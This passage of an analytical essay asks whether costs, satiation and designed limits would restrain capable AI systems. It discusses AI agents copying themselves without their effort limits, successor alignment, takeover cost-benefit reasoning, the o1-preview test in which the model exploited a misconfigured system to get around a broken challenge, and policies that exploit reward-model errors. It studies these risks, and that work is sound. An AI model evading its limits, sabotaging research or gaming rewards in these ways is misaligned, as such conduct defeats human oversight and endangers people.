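Hägele and colleagues also asked whether larger models fail less consistently. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In their survey, 15 people drew up and ranked lists of animals, people, organizations and AI models. Entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be judged less coherent by another.

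A third experiment trained small neural networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The largest network had about 5 million parameters, roughly a hundred times as many as the smallest. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point. As network size increased, systematic error (bias) fell faster than inconsistency (variance).

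RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that most of the experiments showed larger models becoming more consistent or staying the same. He added that the small networks missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, not because they were aiming somewhere else. His main complaint was that the original paper wrote "incoherence" rather than "error-incoherence". A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but would hardly ever make a mistake, which he did not find reassuring if its goals were harmful.

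Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the study, replied that two of its three main comparisons did show smarter systems making less consistent errors. But those two are the survey and the small networks, so the evidence on size remains mixed for language models. He apologized for overstatements in the accompanying blog post, and Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent in their revised summary. He still defended the central idea, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce errors but not to change what kind of errors remain, so it is worth measuring which kind will dominate in more capable systems.

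RobertM's example only partly supports his argument. The measure compares a model's behavior with the intended behavior, so a model that reliably pursued a harmful goal would have a large bias, not a tiny one. But he is right that a high share of variance doesn't indicate the total amount of harm.

### Single-minded within a run

Bias and variance make a poor test of single-mindedness because they are measured across separate attempts, while an agent can be single-minded within one attempt. Suppose a model in BioBlue's fourth simulation takes only A in half of its runs and only B in the other half. Its average is five units of each, the ideal split, so it has no bias. Hägele and colleagues' measure would put its error-incoherence at 100%, even though the model completely neglected one stock in every run.

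The three printed runs in which GPT-4o-mini overate for B show the same problem, ending 131, 227 and 10,978 units above the target. About 64% of the squared error in those results is variance, even though the model overshot every time. That percentage is only an illustration, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose the runs as examples of failure.

The measure can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model look goal-directed when it isn't. A model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle makes perfectly consistent errors without pursuing anything. Sohl-Dickstein accepted a similar point about a broken model that gives one answer to every question.

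Inconsistency across runs offers some protection. Sohl-Dickstein argued that if a model's unintended goals differ from one copy to the next, the copies are less likely to work toward the same bad outcome. That would help against a plan that needs many copies or many months. It would help much less if a single run controlled a drug dose or a company's purchasing and kept raising the amount by five.

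The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. BioBlue's models could reply only with zero or a positive number, which is partly why their drift looks like maximizing when it could easily be a lasting error. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a less restrictive test, Vending-Bench (2025), in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine over a long period. Every model failed in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went off on tangents from which they seldom recovered, and these mistakes would not help an agent trying to make as much money as possible.

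*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that the original instructions influence a model's actions less as a task goes on, even if the model still understands them. This could cause both kinds of failure. The post predicts that it accounts for most of the inconsistency that Hägele and colleagues measured, and suggests repeating the goal just before a decision to see whether the model corrects itself. Nobody seems to have tried this on the failures in either study. In BioBlue the models read the current levels and the latest reward at every step and still drifted, so a reminder of the facts alone did not prevent the failure.

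A better test of single-mindedness would place obstacles between the model and its apparent goal. If GPT-4o-mini had the goal of getting more of B, it should look for another source when its food ran out, and give up some of A to get it. We would not expect either behavior from a model that was only continuing a pattern. Neither study tried this, so BioBlue's runaway levels are better evidence that a model can lose track of how much is enough than that it has a hidden goal of getting more.

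## Can an agent get rid of its own limits?

BioBlue's models accidentally lost track of how much was enough. A more capable agent might remove a limit on purpose, by changing itself or by handing the work to an agent without it.

### From satisficer to maximizer

Stuart Armstrong raised this problem in 2011, in a short post called *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. A satisficer can turn itself into a maximizer, and a maximizer with the same utility function and knowledge should do at least as well as the satisficer. So if staying a satisficer is good enough, becoming a maximizer is too, unless the change uses too many resources.

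*Soft optimizer*, an encyclopedia entry on AIs meant to avoid extreme solutions, gives the example of an AI that needs a 95% chance of producing at least one pink car. It could probably reach that probability by replacing itself with a maximizer. The AI may not even have to rewrite itself, because it could set up other optimizers instead. A person does this on a small scale by installing a thermostat, which pushes one room toward one temperature, and an AI would find many similar opportunities.

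Critics objected that the agent would have to work out how to rewrite itself and might make a mistake. It might also expect a maximizer to think about every decision forever, but Althaus (2015) points out in *In Praise of Maximizing* that a rational maximizer takes opportunity costs into account, so it would stop when more thought wasn't worth it. Rewriting itself would still use resources, but that may not deter a satisficer. Suppose its threshold is 100 paperclips, and it expects to make 150 if it stays as it is but only 110 if it changes, because rewriting itself takes so much electricity. A maximizer would turn the change down, but the satisficer might accept it, since 110 is still enough.

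Critics also objected that a satisficer doesn't want to become a maximizer. Its rule permits the change without favoring it, so what happens depends on which acceptable option the agent thinks of first. This is a fair correction to the title of Armstrong's post, but the agent might still change. If the best plan the satisficer can find yields 80 paperclips, and it expects a maximizer to find one that yields 120, it has a reason to change. Even without such a reason, it might change by chance. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the change at each decision has a 63% chance of having changed after a thousand decisions. It would be unlikely to change back, because a maximizer expects to get less of what it wants by becoming a satisficer.

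*Satisficer*, a forum's index of posts, lists several that Armstrong wrote on the subject in 2015. By then he thought the real problem was that the satisficer's rule leaves its behavior undefined. In 2017 he found that some designs do resist becoming maximizers. A ceiling in the rule could produce this resistance. An agent that accepts only plans expected to yield between 100 and 120 paperclips would refuse to become a machine that makes as many as possible. It could still agree to become a machine that maximizes the chance of landing in that range, which would bring back the endless recounting.

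### An AI that dislikes effort

The researcher Steven Byrnes described a similar escape for an agent limited by its dislike of effort. His imaginary AI wants only to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. It won't build a fortress around the bin to make the paperclips slightly safer, because that is too much work. But it can rent a server and copy its own code and trained model onto it, leaving out the part that makes effort unpleasant. The copy then works tirelessly to raise the chance of success from 99.99% to 99.9999%, and the original gets a small benefit for almost no effort. Byrnes compared this to a person in debt who takes a stimulant to concentrate at a desk job.

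He didn't think an AI's other interests would prevent this, because the AI could pursue them while its copy built a fortress.

An agent can easily make a copy of itself without the dislike of effort only if that dislike is a separate part of the program. If a neural network had learned the dislike in training, it would probably be hard to separate from everything else the network had learned. Many of the limits on today's models are separate, though. An effort setting is a single value, and a hard cap on tokens is part of the software around the model. An agent with permission to start another model could choose a higher setting or leave out the cap without understanding how the model works inside.

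Roland Pihlakas, a BioBlue researcher, agreed that an AI might do what Byrnes described but argued that it would be responsible for whatever its copy did, just as the law does not let people set machines loose and disown the results. This gives the AI a reason to hold back if it expects to be caught and cares about the penalty. The captains of the *Dalniy Vostok* held back for three days for the same reason, until missing their target became the greater danger.

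Pihlakas also rejected the setup, arguing that nobody should give a powerful agent a single objective. Before launching a copy, an agent with several objectives would consider how the fortress might affect the others. This is a better answer than the one about liability because it works even if nobody is watching. However, it relies on the agent's other goals rather than its dislike of effort, and it works only if those goals cover the damage the copy would do. A goal such as having lunch wouldn't restrain the agent, because the fortress wouldn't interfere with it.

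His remaining replies describe how a well-made copy would behave. It would see that each extra meter of wall adds less safety than the one before, and would turn to other work. It would also ask what the paperclips were for. If someone is coming to collect them, nobody needs a wall that keeps 100 in the bin forever. This is sensible, but Byrnes's AI has no reason to make a copy like that, because it wants the fortress and only dislikes building it.

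### The successor that takes everything

An agent might have a more selfish reason not to delegate, since the new agent could turn on it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) models this danger using the "jungle" economy of economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, where agents take things by force instead of trading. Each agent can seize everything owned by any less powerful agent.

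People in the model range in power from $s=0$ to $s=1$, and a person with power $s$ owns $f(s)$. A paperclip AI starts with no power but can acquire a level $y$ at a cost of $c(y)$. It then has

$$\int_0^y f(s)\,ds-c(y)$$

left for making paperclips. The AI takes everything if, all the way up the scale, the next person's property is worth more than the extra power needed to seize it. For example, suppose that everyone owns the same amount and the total is 1. If $c(y)=y^2/4$, the AI takes everything and has 0.75 left after paying for its power. If $c(y)=y^2$, it stops at $y=0.5$, because beyond that point more power costs more than it brings in.

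So far the model contains only an ordinary rising cost, which better technology could lower. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. The paperclip AI therefore has to decide whether to switch on such a specialist.

1. The specialist wants power and nothing else, so it will spend whatever it can get on becoming more powerful.

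2. The paperclip AI has no power, so the specialist will soon be able to seize its resources.

3. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips. If it leaves the specialist off, it makes some. It leaves the specialist off.

The paperclip AI would still switch on AIs that do research, because they do not gather power and it can withhold resources from them. Since it can't seize anything, it has to trade for its steel, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot leave people worse off. His AI has the same open-ended goal as Bostrom's and holds back only because it faces the same control problem that people face when they build an AI.

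### How much the model assumes

In this economy, the stronger agent always wins, using power takes no resources, and weaker agents cannot form alliances. If power were more limited, a paperclip AI might keep some control over a specialist, for instance through its electricity supply, and would then risk less by switching it on.

The assumption about self-improvement matters more. Gans acknowledges that if an AI could improve itself and stay committed to its original goal, it wouldn't need a specialist, and the takeover would happen after all. He doesn't try to settle whether an AI could do this. elifland and niplav call this problem "successor alignment" in their piece of that name. An AI has to solve it to build more capable successors that are aligned with itself.

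Gans considers getting around this by building a specialist whose goal is to collect resources and hand them over. He objects that the specialist would have to switch itself off after that, and that if it saw any chance the paperclip AI might need it again, it would stay on and keep gathering power. But as with the recounting of paperclips, even a tiny cost that the specialist cared about would eventually stop it.

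*AI and the paperclip problem*, a forum discussion of Gans's work, includes a further objection that a paperclip AI has code describing its goal and could copy that code into a successor, which is much easier than turning human values into code. A reply points out that having such code is different from having it in a module that the AI can take out and reuse.

The other objection is that the AI doesn't need to be sure its successor would keep its goal. Suppose the AI can make a billion paperclips in its factory, while a successor that kept its goal would make $10^{30}$. If the AI values every clip equally, it should build the successor even if the chance of success is only slightly better than one in $10^{21}$. A human researcher might gain by waiting for someone else to solve the problem, but the AI wouldn't, because nobody else wants to build a paperclip maximizer.

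This objection depends heavily on the shape of the agent's utility function. Suppose a failed attempt would leave the agent that values $n$ paperclips at $100\ln(n)$ with a single clip, which is worth nothing to it. A billion clips are worth about 2,072 to this agent and $10^{30}$ are worth about 6,908, so it should build the successor only if the chance of success is at least 30%. Because each additional clip is worth less to it than the last, it needs much better odds than an agent that values every clip equally.

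### Copies, upgrades and new minds

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, reaches a conclusion like Gans's without relying on his assumptions. He doubts that an AI could pass on its goals by copying its goal code into a successor, because it may not care about the goal that the code describes. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests that each required a key. When they placed it somewhere with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest. An AI rewarded for making paperclips might similarly have learned to value bending metal. A successor trained with the same rewards might discover that casting paperclips is faster and learn to value casting. It would make more paperclips, but the first AI would consider this a waste of metal.

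Salib expects AIs to understand the danger of self-improvement before they can improve themselves, and to be able to improve themselves before they can do it safely. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter machine might have other goals, but few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". They may not get their way, because AI companies already give their models research tasks, and a model's reluctance would slow the work only if the model acted on it.

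The danger from a successor is greatest when an AI trains a new mind and smallest when it changes little. Salib accepts that running on faster hardware would be a relatively low-risk improvement. An exact copy has the same goals as the original, but the two can still be rivals. If an AI wants to maximize the metal that it bends itself, its copy wants to maximize the metal that the copy bends. Byrnes's AI avoids this problem because both versions want 100 paperclips in the same bin. It also isn't trying to build anything smarter than itself. So even if fear of a successor stopped the AI from designing a new and more powerful mind, it would do little to stop the escape that Byrnes described.

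An AI that feared successors could still do harm. Salib suggests that it might try to stop people from building them by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code.

### Which costs carry over

To compare these reasons for not delegating, suppose that Byrnes's AI values success at 1 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, which a fortress would eliminate. The AI dislikes the effort of building the fortress as much as losing 0.01, and the effort of starting a copy only as much as losing 0.00001.

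| Who builds the fortress | What the AI takes into account | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | its own effort | −0.0099 |
| A copy | the AI's own effort | +0.00009 |
| A copy | the AI's effort and the copy's | −0.00991 |
| A copy | the AI's own effort, and one chance in 1,000 that the copy ruins everything | −0.00091 |

If the AI counts only its own effort, it won't build a fortress itself but will have a copy build one. It won't delegate if it also counts the copy's work. It also won't delegate if the chance of disaster from the copy is above nine in 100,000, because the risk then outweighs the benefit. That risk shrinks as the AI gets better at making reliable copies, and at one chance in a million the AI would go ahead. Solving successor alignment would make delegation safe for the AI and so remove this reason for restraint.

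Counting the copy's effort works no matter how reliable the copy is. But the AI would also have to count everyone else's effort, or it could hire a builder instead of making the copy.

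## Would costs restrain a highly capable AI?

An AI that removed every limit in its own program would still face limits in the world. Matter and energy are scarce, other stars are far away, and people defend what they own. Each of these could restrain some AIs, depending on their goals.

### Scarce resources and incomplete goals

Scarcity forces an AI to make trade-offs, but only among the things its goal includes, so it need not push the AI toward balance more broadly. For a paperclip maximizer, the only opportunity cost is lost paperclips. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens to the things a goal leaves out.

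In this model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each. All the attributes share one resource limit, and each has a minimum. A robot pursues a proxy that counts only some of the attributes, and the proxy's value always rises with more of any attribute it counts. A short proof shows that if the robot improves the proxy until the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum.

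1. Suppose the world settles with an omitted attribute above its minimum.

2. The robot could lower that attribute slightly, which would free some of the shared resource.

3. It could use this to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and the proxy would rise.

4. The robot was therefore not finished, so the world could not have settled there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a program that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Suppose these four share a budget of 10 units, none can fall below zero, and people value each at the square root of its level. The proxy is revenue plus quality, the two that are easier to measure.

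| Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.47 |

The program helps people until it reaches the even split, then harms them. As it gains its last 0.2 units of proxy, people lose 0.59 in value, more than a tenth of what they had left.

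With a budget of 20, diversity and well-being would still end at zero, but people would get 6.32 from revenue and quality alone, as much as from the best division of a budget of 10. This is only because square roots let more of one thing make up for the loss of another, whereas no amount of ad revenue would make up for a lack of breathable air. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad.

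So the omitted attributes suffer because of scarcity. Without a shared limit, the program could raise revenue without reducing well-being. A person can avoid the damage by revising the proxy regularly, but only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world only slightly between revisions. The person therefore has to revise the proxy more often when the robot works faster.

Both theorems also assume that the robot's goal is open-ended, so more of whatever the proxy counts is always better. Scarcity ruins what the goal omits only under that assumption. Suppose three units each of revenue and quality fully met the program's goal. That would leave four units for diversity and well-being, and if each got two, people's utility would be 6.29, almost the best possible.

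### One want that never fills up

Bostrom distinguishes wants that modest resources can satisfy from wants that more resources always serve better. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but hardly anyone hoards oxygen at home. An AI whose wants were all of the first kind might need only one power plant and have little reason to take anything else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reply that a single open-ended want is enough to keep an AI from being satisfied. They argue this in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI has a million units of energy. Ten units fully satisfy its main wants, which are worth 1,000 to it. It also has a faint open-ended want, and each unit spent on it is worth one millionth.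 The AI spends ten units on its main wants and the other 999,990 on the faint one, even though this adds only about 1 to the total value.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI with many complicated wants is more likely to have at least one that is open-ended. If an AI had 20 wants and each had an independent 10% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 88%. The wants would not be independent, though, since the same training would produce them all.

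Training could accidentally give an AI an open-ended goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers rewards that give some credit for a means as well as for the end it serves. Suppose reaching the end earns 100 points, but the agent must then wait 1,000 steps, earning nothing, before it can try again. Keeping the means earns 5 points a step, while pursuing the end averages about 0.1, so the best policy under this reward is to keep the means and never use it. An AI that learned to value money or computing power this way could keep collecting them even if it had no use for them.

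Adding up wants also assumes that they don't oppose each other. Someone who wants more money may still refuse to rob a bank. Similarly, an AI that objected to taking other people's things might leave them alone, however much taking them would serve its open-ended want. Satiation can therefore restrain an AI only if every want has a level that counts as enough. Otherwise, restraint has to come from another want that opposes the open-ended one.

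### Six hours of sunlight

Even an AI with an open-ended goal would have no reason to expand if expansion used more resources than it brought in. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates what it would take to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy.

The plan starts with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. The collectors power more mining, so the process speeds up, and after 31 years Mercury is gone and a swarm of collectors surrounds the Sun. Launchers then use the energy to fire probes at other galaxies. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The table shows how long the swarm would take to collect the energy for each kind of probe.

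| Rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

If just one of the 1.5 billion fusion probes built the same kind of swarm around a star like the Sun, that swarm would collect as much energy in six hours as the whole launch used.

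Nobody has built such a machine. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will be able to copy anything nature does and automate any task. If the machine weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the six hours would become 11,400 years, which is still short compared with journeys of billions of years.

They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. A probe at 99% of light speed would not survive a collision with even a tiny grain, so they send spares. The number needed for one probe to arrive is

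$$R=e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ is the area of the probe's front and $\rho$ is the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant galaxies this gives about 31 probes, which they round up to 40. Because $\rho$ is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise the number to about 700 trillion, and collecting the energy would take around five billion years. Slower probes would suffer much less. By the same formula, fusion probes would need at most about 1,000 per galaxy in place of two.

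An impatient AI might not launch any of them, because it would have to spend the energy now and wait millions of years for the return. The nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light-years away. If the AI cared 1% less about results for each year of delay, even a return of $10^{30}$ times the energy spent would not justify waiting more than about 7,000 years.

But that much impatience would not stop the AI from dismantling Mercury. The first panels would supply roughly 3 gigawatts and the finished swarm about $10^{26}$ watts. For the 31-year wait to outweigh that gain, the AI would have to value a result about 70% less with each year of delay.

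An AI could also have a reason to expand even if it had no use for what it reached. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization with no use for other galaxies might send probes there to stop rivals from taking them. The cost of expansion would deter a highly capable AI from expanding only if it cared little about anything beyond the next few years, or wanted nothing that distant resources could provide or protect.

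### The price of leaving people alone

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI that took over the rest of the solar system would leave the Earth to people, though it could. They compare people's position to that of chimpanzees. Few humans want to harm chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are endangered because humans want land and wood.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that sparing people would take so few resources that even a very slight concern for them could be enough. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That would use less than a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Like the faint want that took nearly all the energy, a faint want to spare people could be satisfied if it used little that the AI needed for its other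 wants.

Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence would give up little by leaving the Earth its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he puts the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth at 0.000000045%. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it. The low price matters only if he wants what the money would buy. People could survive on even less than the Earth's sunlight, since 8 billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, or two parts in $10^{15}$ of the Sun's output.

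The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an AI would care about people at all. Christiano thinks a mind with many messy preferences could easily end up caring slightly about the people who made it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such concern to appear unless developers know how to put it there, and he thinks they don't know how.

Even an AI that cared slightly about humans might not give up the resources needed to spare them. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable galaxies is still an entire galaxy, and that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. The author replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to give up that small share, which humans often show. Few people, for example, would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

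Suppose each of the two paperclip agents from the worked example controls 4.1 billion galaxies and could spare humanity by giving up a billionth of its resources. The agent that values every galaxy equally would lose about four galaxies, so it would spare people only if it valued their survival at least that much. The agent that values $n$ galaxies at $100\ln(n)$ would lose only 0.0000001 units of value, compared with the 69 it would gain by doubling its holdings, so an extremely faint concern for people would be enough for it to spare them.

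*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists cases in which an AI's slight concern for people would still fail to protect them. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be racing other AIs that would overtake it, or never get around to such a minor priority. The post's guess is that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction, and that the survivors would lose control of their future. Even if sparing people took few resources, an AI would do it only if it valued their survival more than what else it could do with those resources.

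### When people fight back

People would resist an AI that tried to take over. Katja Grace, who wrote AI Impacts' list of counterarguments, says that she has many goals and that trying to take over the universe would be a poor way to achieve almost any of them. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply that earlier work already answers her objections or that a slightly different version of the argument for AI risk avoids them. The relevant version here concerns an AI with a much better chance of taking over than she has.

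Suppose a takeover would give an AI everything it wants if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Cooperating would give the AI a share $s$ of what it wants, but only if people keep their side of the deal, which it believes they will do with probability $q$. A takeover is the better choice only if its chance of success is above $s\times q$.

| Share it gets by cooperating | Trust that people will pay | Chance of success needed |
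|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 99% | 90% | 89% |
| 99% | 50% | 49.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| One billionth | 90% | about one in a billion |

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers deliberately satisfy an AI's modest wants, meaning those that take few resources to satisfy. For example, if an AI mainly wants high scores for its work, developers could guarantee it a high score as long as they don't catch it undermining them. This would do less for an AI that also had ambitious wants. If 90% of its motivation came from modest wants and 10% from ambitious ones, satisfying the modest ones would leave it motivated mostly by the ambitious ones, although it would still risk losing its rewards if it got caught.

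A stronger AI is more likely to succeed at taking over, but the chance of success that would make an attempt worthwhile stays the same. Redwood Research accepts that an AI vastly more powerful than humanity might take over even if it had only wants that take few resources to satisfy. At that point, an AI in the first row would gain at most 1% of what it wants by taking over, so even a mild reluctance to harm people could stop it. An AI in the last row would have had a reason to try long before it became that powerful.

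Resistance can also make an AI more violent. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that weaker AIs would kill a larger share of people during a takeover, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning without doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI with modest wants might see people as a threat, since people could build a rival AI. Conflict may therefore be most dangerous when an AI is strong enough to win but too weak to ignore its opponents. The prospect of a fight is a good deterrent only if the AI already gets most of what it wants from people and trusts them to keep providing it.

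### Trade with a stronger partner

An AI could also get resources from people by trading with them. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything faster. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but trade still saves Freedonia one hour of work out of 26 and Sylvania five hours out of 50.

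But the principle shows only that trade is better than no trade. Freedonia would gain more from conquest than from trade if it could easily seize Sylvania's land and save two hours by using it. Likewise, a paperclip maximizer would trade only as long as seizing what it wanted used more resources than trading for it.

An AI that still needed human workers, factories and power plants could lose a lot by attacking the people who run them. It would lose less as it learned to build machines that did the same work with less land and energy. Cars replaced horses in a similar way, and *But why would the AI kill us* notes that the horses still around are there because some people like them. A highly capable AI would keep trading with people indefinitely only if it wanted something that machines could not supply with fewer resources, such as human company.

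### Jobs that end

Many AI systems may never have a reason to seize anything, because people give them limited jobs, such as designing a bridge by a set date. Drexler objects in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that studies of superintelligence usually imagine a rational agent with a utility function, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing superintelligence*, he says that AI systems provide services "in bounded time with bounded resources".

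Drexler also doubts that AI systems will develop a drive to survive. Evolution favored animals that stayed alive, but developers train models to do tasks well, and a model's survival is not part of the training objective. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he accepts that a system which persistently pursued unbounded goals would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, but he claims that a system can be very capable without having such goals.

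Yudkowsky replies that companies want AI for hard problems, such as curing cancer, and that training on hard problems teaches a system not to give up. His example is OpenAI's o1-preview model. In a 2024 security test, the model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text.

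The model found a way around an obstacle its testers hadn't intended, which supports Yudkowsky's point about persistence. But a system can work persistently at a task and still stop when it's done. The model got around the obstacle to finish a limited task, and nothing in the account suggests that it had any goal beyond the text.

Competition is a harder problem for Drexler's view. Yudkowsky points out that if one company built an easygoing AI, it or its rivals would then build a more profitable one. Customers may also want AI to do some jobs that never end, such as running a business or defending a country. A deadline also restrains a system less as it gets faster, as with the milk-fetching AI. Limited assignments would keep a highly capable AI from seizing resources only if its own goals ended with the assignment and the assignment was small.

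## Can limits be designed into an AI system?

If a designer can't rely on an AI system being given only small tasks, they can try to build restraint into how it chooses. They could penalize unusual behavior, restrict the system to fairly ordinary plans, have it aim for a target instead of a maximum, or make too much of a result count as badly as too little. They could also cap the time or computation the system gets without changing its goals.

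### A penalty for changing

Developers often train language models to write answers that people rate highly. People can't rate every answer, so a second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Its predictions are a proxy, and they are least reliable for text unlike anything that people have rated. Developers therefore penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version they started with. Training looks for the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing what to write, that maximizes

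$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi)]-\lambda\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $U$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_0$ is the reference model and $D$ is the KL divergence. This is Ortega and Braun's formula for an agent with a default, except that the developer sets the price $\lambda$. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations of this kind of training use the KL penalty as of 2026. A model that pushes its score too far may start to write nonsense.

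*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly large errors in the reward model become rare. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The paper writes the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Errors are light-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, for example as $e^{-t}$. They are heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential, for example as $1/t^3$.

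A model can exploit heavy-tailed errors as follows.

1. Take all the outputs with an error above $t$, and raise their combined probability to $1/t$. The model now writes one of them once in $t$ tries and gains at least $t$ each time, so its average score rises by about 1 or a little more.

2. If these outputs originally had probability $F(t)$, the KL divergence is roughly $\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1/t}{F(t)}$.

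3. With light tails, the logarithm is close to $t$, so the divergence approaches 1. With heavy tails, the logarithm is only $2\ln t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ grows.

| Size of error, $t$ | How often the model exploits it | KL divergence, light tails | KL divergence, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.013 |
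| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.0017 |

The model in the last row answers as before 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise writes something that the reward model wildly overrates. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the model could raise its average score by any amount this way, with almost no penalty and no improvement in the usefulness of its answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

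Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts from an ordinary chat model were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. So were the smaller model's scores on random tokens, but it was unclear whether the larger model's scores on 30,000 random sequences were light-tailed. A search for sequences that the larger model overrates found little to exploit. Writing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02. It would also mean a KL divergence of 13.4 from the chat model, which would almost never write that sequence.

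These results are mildly reassuring about two small, old models. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and errors are probably related to quality. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appear light-tailed, but in earlier experiments they cite, true performance fell when the KL divergence grew too large. The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the reward would rule out such policies, but a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

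A different penalty may work better. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. Its order-2 version is

$$D_2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\ln\sum_x\frac{\pi(x)^2}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Because of the squaring, multiplying the probability of a rare output many times over greatly increases this divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, it rises from 2.4 at $t=10$ to 9.2 at $t=10{,}000$, while the KL divergence falls nearly to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite for a broad family of heavy-tailed errors. They also tested the limit on deliberately heavy-tailed rewards and on attacks that search for overrated token sequences. In both tests, higher-order versions limited extreme scores better than KL did and kept the proxy closer to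 a more trustworthy reward.

### Picking from the best ordinary plans

A large enough gain in utility can outweigh a KL penalty of any size. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design in 2015, the quantilizer, for which this is not true. It starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, so that (ignoring ties at the cutoff)

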